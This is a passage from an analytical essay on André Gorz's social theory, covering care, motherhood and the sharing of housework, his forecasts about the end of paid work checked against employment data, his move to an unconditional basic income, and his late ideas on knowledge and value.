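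Gorz borrowed the word "housewifization" from von Werlhof to describe the transfer of housewives' tasks to a poor and marginal group of workers. Battistoni notes, however, that von Werlhof and the sociologist Maria Mies used it to mean that employers could pay women less, and give them worse conditions, by treating them as housewives whatever work they did. Gorz turned a sociological claim about women into one about the poor in general.

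### Motherhood and care as gifts

Gorz objected even more strongly to a wage for motherhood. He accepted that mothers should have an allowance, but thought the reason for paying it mattered. He argued that an allowance paid for the mother's sake leaves her free to raise her child as she sees fit, but if the state pays her for supplying useful children, it can set conditions and treat her as what he called a surrogate mother for society. He pointed to Nazi Germany, which sterilised some women and encouraged others to bear children for the regime. For the same reason, he thought nurseries were justified because they let women develop both as mothers and as citizens, and needed no economic justification.

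The warning about conditions is serious, but payment for useful work does not always bring control over the worker's life. An employer pays a nurse because she is useful, but has no claim on her after her shift. Gorz could reply that a mother's work has no set hours, so a state that pays for it gains a claim on much more of her life.

His description of motherhood is harder to defend. He moved from pregnancy, which only the mother experiences, to all the work of bringing up a child, as if one led naturally to the other. He wrote that the relation between mother and child "is not a social relation". But a father can feed, wash and comfort a child, and whether he does so depends a good deal on custom, wages and working hours. Selma James, as Battistoni quotes her, held that women become housewives only because they are trained for it almost from birth. Gorz came close to admitting that someone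 else could fill the mother's role when he referred elsewhere in the *Critique* to a child's attachment to its mother "or to the person performing the mothering role".

Gorz described care in general as giving of oneself. A doctor or teacher needs an income, but the patient or pupil must be able to trust that money is not the motive. He therefore concluded that volunteers do such work best. He expected mutual-aid networks to take over part of it as paid work fell to between twenty and thirty hours a week.

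The conclusion does not follow, because a nurse on a fixed salary earns nothing extra from having more patients. Pay therefore need not corrupt her motives, as Gorz had accepted for firefighters. Relying on volunteers also carries an obvious risk that most of them would be women, as most of the people doing unpaid work in Finland were. Gorz did not say how a neighbourhood would prevent this.

Paid domestic workers have had their own reasons to distrust the language of gifts. Carolyn Reed, who led an American organisation of household workers founded in 1971, said, "I don't want a family. I need a job." Battistoni quotes her to show that these workers know why they do the work.

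Gorz did include some safeguards. He attacked a French minister's plan for a "convivial sector" of low-paid care jobs for unemployed young people, and he ruled out cutting public services in the hope that volunteers would fill the gap. He also liked a proposal by Ulf Fink, a Berlin politician, that volunteers who looked after disabled old people should earn a right to the same help later. But a right to future care is a form of compensation, which suggests that even sympathetic planners did not expect to rely on freely given care alone.

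### Would men use the time to share the work?

Gorz expected his general remedy, shorter hours without loss of income, to let men and women share both paid work and housework. He argued that women were exploited in the family because marriage was not fully a union of equals, and that the answer was to make it one. He cited findings that most people's ideal was for both partners to work part-time and pursue a second activity together.

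Cutting the Finnish man's working day by two hours would give him enough time to do half the housework. Suppose he did 1.9 hours of it a day and the woman 5.3, which fits the survey's total. For each to do 3.6 hours, he would have to add 1.7. But the cut would free two hours for her as well, and these figures don't determine how they would divide the housework.

The figures for children suggest that lack of time is not the whole explanation. Daughters did about 70 per cent more housework than sons, which a difference in working hours between husbands and wives cannot account for. The survey does not show what would happen if working hours fell, but it suggests that families were already teaching girls to do more housework.

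Davis saw a similar problem among men who had begun to do their share of the housework. She asked how many of them still thought of it as "helping" their partners. She also doubted that equal sharing would be enough, because housework would remain oppressive whoever did it. Gorz expected housework to become more satisfying once people had time for it and did it as equals.

Gorz thought relations in the home should rest on consent, without outside interference, and that a couple who called on the law to settle their duties had already ceased to be a union. This left a woman whose husband would not do his share of the housework with little recourse except to put up with it or leave. The rest of Gorz's programme would help her more than his theory of the family does, because a job and an income of her own would make it easier to leave.

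## Whether work ended: the employment record and Gorz's revisions

Gorz expected paid jobs to become scarce. Most of what he wrote about this describes trends in general terms, but a few statements are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Where Gorz made it |
|---|---|
| Growth cannot restore full employment | *Farewell*, 1980 (p. 3 of the 1982 English edition) |
| Most people already belong to a group without job security or a definite class | *Farewell*, 1980 (p. 69) |
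| Automation will soon largely eliminate even this group's casual jobs | *Farewell*, 1980 (p. 69) |
| The total hours of paid work are falling by 1 to 2 per cent a year | *Critique*, 1988 (p. 214 of the 1989 English edition) |
| If trends continue, half the active population will be unemployed, semi-unemployed or doing odd jobs within about ten years | *Critique*, 1988 (p. 225), citing Lecher |

Granter and Aroles think that Gorz had retreated from "the majority" to about half by 1989. But Lecher expected another quarter to hold insecure jobs, which would leave three people in four without a secure one.

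### Jobs and hours

Far more people have jobs now than when Gorz wrote *Farewell*. According to official figures, employment rose between 1980 and 2023 from about 22 million to more than 28 million in France, and from about 99 million to about 161 million in the United States. Population growth explains only part of the increase. In 2024 about 69 per cent of French people aged 15 to 64 had a job, the highest share since the series began in 1975.

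Gorz called full employment "absolutely impossible" to achieve through growth. Whether it returned depends on the country. French unemployment has rarely fallen below 7 per cent since the early 1980s, so his forecast has held there. In Germany and the United States, unemployment fell to between 3 and 4 per cent before the pandemic and again after it, which most economists would call full employment or close to it.

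The German figures also show why a count of jobs can mislead. They start in 1991 because earlier series leave out East Germany, and all are rounded.

| Germany | People employed | Hours per worker per year | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 39 million | 1,550 | 60 billion |
| 2005 | 39 million | 1,430 | 56 billion |
| 2023 | 46 million | 1,340 | 62 billion |

Between 1991 and 2023 the number of people employed in Germany rose by 18 per cent, but total hours rose by only about 3 per cent, because the average worker put in 14 per cent fewer hours. If everyone had still worked the 1991 average of 1,550 hours a year, the work done in 2023 would have required only 40 million people. So about six of the seven million extra jobs came from shorter hours. Gorz could fairly claim that Germany had shared out its work, as he recommended. But much of the sharing was through part-time jobs at part-time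 pay, and he had wanted shorter hours for everyone without loss of income.

His forecast for total hours was much less accurate. If hours had fallen by 1 to 2 per cent a year from 1991, Germany would have needed only 31 to 44 billion hours of work in 2023. Gorz had some reason for confidence in the 1990s, when German hours were falling, but they recovered after 2005.

Gorz's arithmetic was sound, but he wrongly assumed that output per hour would keep growing by 3 to 4 per cent a year. In Germany it has grown by little more than 1 per cent a year since 1991, roughly as fast as output, so total hours have barely changed.

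In the *Critique*, Gorz noted one likely cause of the slowdown, which was that productivity rose slowly in hospitals, schools and catering. He added that these sectors would have to take on more people if hours fell. He did not conclude that average productivity growth would fall as such services became a larger share of the economy. Suppose output per hour grows by 4 per cent a year in industry and not at all in services. If each accounts for half of the economy, the average is 2 per cent. Once industry has shrunk to a quarter, the average is 1 per cent, even if factories automate as fast as before.

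### Why the casual jobs survived

Automation did not eliminate casual jobs either, and low pay may be part of the reason. Granter and Aroles cite Aaron Benanav and Jason Smith, who both argued in 2020 that workers replaced by machines in one sector look for jobs in another. Their competition holds down wages there, so employers have little reason to buy machines.

Suppose a machine that does one cleaner's work costs 20,000 euros a year. An employer who pays each cleaner 25,000 euros will buy it. But if workers laid off by factory automation bring the wage down to 18,000, the employer will keep the cleaner instead of automating.

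This argument supports Gorz's fear that people who lost industrial jobs would end up in badly paid services. It also explains why he was wrong to expect machines to take the service jobs next. But the argument holds only where wages can fall. If a legal minimum kept the cleaner's wage at 22,000 euros, the employer would buy the machine and the cleaner might become unemployed, as Gorz expected.

Artificial intelligence has revived the forecast. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who has campaigned for a universal income since 1982, argued in *Pour éviter que l'IA ne crée de l'exclusion* (Le Monde, June 2026) that AI leads almost mechanically to such an income. An earlier prediction gives reason for caution. Granter and Aroles recall Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs could disappear, yet ten years later about 17 million more Americans were in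 work. But that estimate concerned what machines might become able to do, and AI can now do far more than it could in 2013. Labour-market studies can test whether hiring has fallen in occupations that AI affects relative to others. Such a fall would be evidence of displacement, but the people not hired may find other work. Only a lasting fall in hours across the economy would show that paid work was running out. Even then, Gorz would have been right about the direction but decades early, since he thought the microelectronics of 1980 was already enough to bring this about.

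### From scarce jobs to insecure ones

By the late 1990s Gorz was putting more weight on the kind of jobs people had. In a 1997 interview, published in French translation as *Quel type de travail prend fin ?* (2017), he said that work in the broad sense would last as long as humanity. He said the regulated, stable job of the post-war decades was ending, a kind of job that had given people their social rights and standing. In *Reclaiming Work*, he compared the importance society still attached to such jobs to the pain an amputee feels in a missing limb.

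Yet he did not withdraw the older claim. In the same interview he said that the volume of wage labour was shrinking ever faster and that promising full employment was the worst possible policy. He had earlier called a return to full employment impossible, but he now conceded that people might object that this was unproven.

Gorz's figures for insecure work were imprecise. In 1997 he said that 55 per cent of workers in England had insecure jobs, and that the share was practically the same in Italy, Germany and France. A year later he put "atypical" jobs at 55 per cent in Italy, 45 per cent in Germany and 40 per cent in France. According to official figures for 2023, about 15 per cent of French employees and 12 per cent of German employees were on temporary contracts, while about 17 per cent of French workers and 30 per cent of German workers were part-time.

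Adding temporary, part-time and self-employed workers comes close to Gorz's totals. Granter and Aroles do something similar when they say that half is not far from current estimates of non-standard work in Europe. But this count includes people who are not insecure, such as a nurse with a permanent contract for 25 hours a week. Gorz knew that part-time work could be secure, because he praised the Netherlands, where 37 per cent of the active population worked part-time with full legal protection.

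Employment looks much less secure when measured by new contracts than by existing jobs. Willy Gianinazzi, Gorz's biographer and the interview's translator, adds in a note that fixed-term contracts made up 87 per cent of hirings in France and lasted 26 days on average. This is compatible with a temporary share of 15 per cent because short contracts have to be refilled often. In a restaurant with ten posts, for example, nine people might stay all year while twelve others fill the tenth post for a month each. Every hiring that year would be temporary even though nine of the ten posts were secure.

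Gorz's claim that work was becoming insecure is better supported than his claim that jobs were running out, especially for young people and other job seekers. In a French study that he cited, 55 per cent of people aged 25 to 39 had been unemployed at least once in recent years, as had 39 per cent of the graduates among them. Stable jobs have become less common, but most employees in France and Germany still have permanent contracts.

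### An income without conditions

Gorz changed his mind more clearly about income. In the *Critique* he wanted everyone to receive a full income for life in return for 20,000 to 30,000 hours of work, which they could spread out as they liked. Employers would pay only for the hours worked, and a public fund would make up the rest with what he called a second cheque. If a worker earned 80,000 francs for 1,600 hours a year and the full-time norm fell to 1,000 hours, the employer would pay 50,000 francs and the fund 30,000. Gorz wanted to finance the fund by taxing products rather than robots, because a tax on robots would discourage firms from automating.

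The fund would keep an account of each person's hours, much as a pension fund does. Someone could work 3,000 hours in two years and take the third year off on full income. Anyone who fell too far behind would get warning letters and eventually lose the second cheque. Gorz dismissed the complaint that this was forced labour, replying that people already had to work for a living and that his scheme would only reduce how much they had to do.

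Gorz set this condition partly because he thought people belonged to a society as equals only if it needed something from them. "If it asks nothing of me, it rejects me", he wrote, and a state that paid people without needing them could stop paying whenever it liked. He also feared that employers would exploit an unconditional income. From 1795, under the Speenhamland system, English parishes topped up the incomes of the rural poor to a minimum tied to the price of bread. According to Gorz, this let landowners replace permanent labourers with day labourers, whom they sent back to live on the parish after the harvest. Flipo (2017), in *André Gorz, de l'existentialisme au salut par les TIC*, says Gorz's main reason was his fear that people would withdraw into private life.

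Gianinazzi's *Vivre une vie qui ne se vit pas* (2012) dates the change to 1996, a year before *Reclaiming Work* appeared in French. That book proposed the unconditional income along with two other measures, which Times Higher Education's *Labour and the death of work* lists as sharing out work and encouraging new forms of cooperation and exchange.

Gorz had four reasons for dropping the condition and explained two of them in a 1998 interview. The first, he wrote in *Miseria del presente, ricchezza del possibile* (2017), was that people now spent far more time acquiring knowledge and skills than using them in direct production, so it was absurd to make their income depend on hours of direct work. He thought it would be just as absurd to pay them only for approved kinds of learning, because officials or employers would decide how people should develop.

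His second reason concerned voluntary work. Jeremy Rifkin wanted to reserve a basic income for people who volunteered in the public interest. Gorz objected that this would turn the income into a wage and the volunteering into a kind of job. The objection fits his earlier view that money should not be the motive for care.

In explaining these reasons, he credited no critic with changing his mind. He mentions Rifkin only as an opponent, and the allies he mentions are German students, who had demanded unrestricted access to education during a 1997 strike. Socialists had objected to the compulsion in his scheme, but he abandoned the quota mainly because he no longer thought counting hours made sense.

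The first reason is strong for a software designer but weak for a waiter. Many of the insecure workers Gorz worried about learned their jobs quickly, and their employers counted every hour. The second reason applies to both, but it is an argument only against requiring unpaid good works, not against requiring a small amount of ordinary paid work, which Gorz had earlier proposed.

Gorz also did not fully answer his earlier worry that people who owe society nothing will not belong to it. He came closest when he discussed the French unemployed movement of the winter of 1997–98. Its members had demanded an adequate income instead of jobs, and he said that nobody had dared to accuse them of wanting to live off others. He took this as a sign that citizenship was beginning to separate from employment, but one protest is weak evidence for such a large change. He responded more practically to the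 danger of cheap labour. He argued that the income had to be high enough for people to refuse bad jobs, and that people needed workshops and exchange networks where they could produce for themselves. He admitted in 1997 that no country could yet pay such an income, because large companies hardly paid any tax. In the meantime he recommended steps such as Denmark's right to a year's leave on 72 per cent of the standard wage.

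Carlo Vercellone, one of the economists who interviewed Gorz in 1998, supported the same income for a different reason. In a 2016 article for the Italian website Effimera, he treats it as primary income, which people earn through production, like a wage, rather than as a transfer from earners to non-earners. The interviewers had suggested that work and free time were becoming harder to separate. If what people learn in their free time makes them more productive, society arguably owes them for it. Gorz rejected this argument because it turned the whole of life into work. He did not want a theory that justified the members of the "knowledge elite" he described, who read, travelled and played sport only to raise their own market value.

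### Knowledge and value

Gorz developed the point about knowledge in *The Immaterial* (2003). He started from Marx's theory of value, in which the labour time a society normally needs to make a product governs what it exchanges for. Software fits this theory badly. Suppose a program takes 10,000 hours to write. If it sells 100 copies, each contains 100 hours of work. If it sells a million, each contains 36 seconds, and one more copy takes almost no work at all. The owner can charge for the program only by preventing others from copying it.

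Gorz concluded that companies in the knowledge economy relied increasingly on rents, meaning income from controlling access to something that could be free. He therefore saw the struggle between proprietary and free software as the start of the central conflict of the age. Flipo recounts that Gorz hoped people would share knowledge over networks and make what they needed with computer-controlled tools in local workshops. By 2007 Gorz thought the exit from capitalism had already begun.

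Gianinazzi reports that Gorz, the philosopher Jean-Marie Vincent and Antonio Negri agreed that labour time could no longer measure value. Gorz inferred that Marx's law of value was disappearing, while the other two held that it survived without this measure. Sobel (2021), in *Le dernier Gorz et la critique de la valeur*, instead reads Gorz as describing a crisis of the law, which dominated people's lives as much as ever.

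These late claims are harder to refute than those of 1980. A rise in total hours is evidence against the forecast that paid work is shrinking, but not evidence about whether hours measure value. If the law of value can be in crisis and still dominate everyone, it is hard to say what evidence would show that there is no crisis. The claim about rents is easier to check and has held up well, since software companies do depend on copyright and on control of their platforms. But Gorz also expected such control to become steadily harder to keep. Granter and Aroles find his hopes for the internet too optimistic, because large companies have closed off so much of it.

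In his last years Gorz turned to a Marxist school called value criticism, whose leading writers included Moishe Postone and Robert Kurz. They see workers and owners as parts of one system driven solely by capital's endless increase in value, whereas most Marxists see capitalism as a conflict between the two. In the value critics' view, workers who fight for higher wages remain inside the system, and a free society would have to abolish wage labour and value altogether. Gorz wrote in July 2007, two months before his death, that he had discovered the school far too late.

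Sobel argues that this enthusiasm rested on a misunderstanding. Gorz had taken his philosophy from Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that circumstances limit people but never determine what they do. For Gorz, even alienated people produce their situation by their own actions, so they can act differently. In Sobel's reading, value criticism excludes this possibility because it treats people as products of the system. Its supporters admit that they do not know how anyone could bring the system down.

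The objection is strong against anyone who accepts the whole doctrine, but Gorz may not have accepted all of it. He could agree with the value critics that competition forces owners as well as workers to behave in certain ways, and still think that some people can resist. Sobel himself quotes late passages in which Gorz calls society a "megamachine" that acts through people, and then says free individuals emerge in its gaps and breakdowns. Gorz's main example was the programmers who gave their software away.
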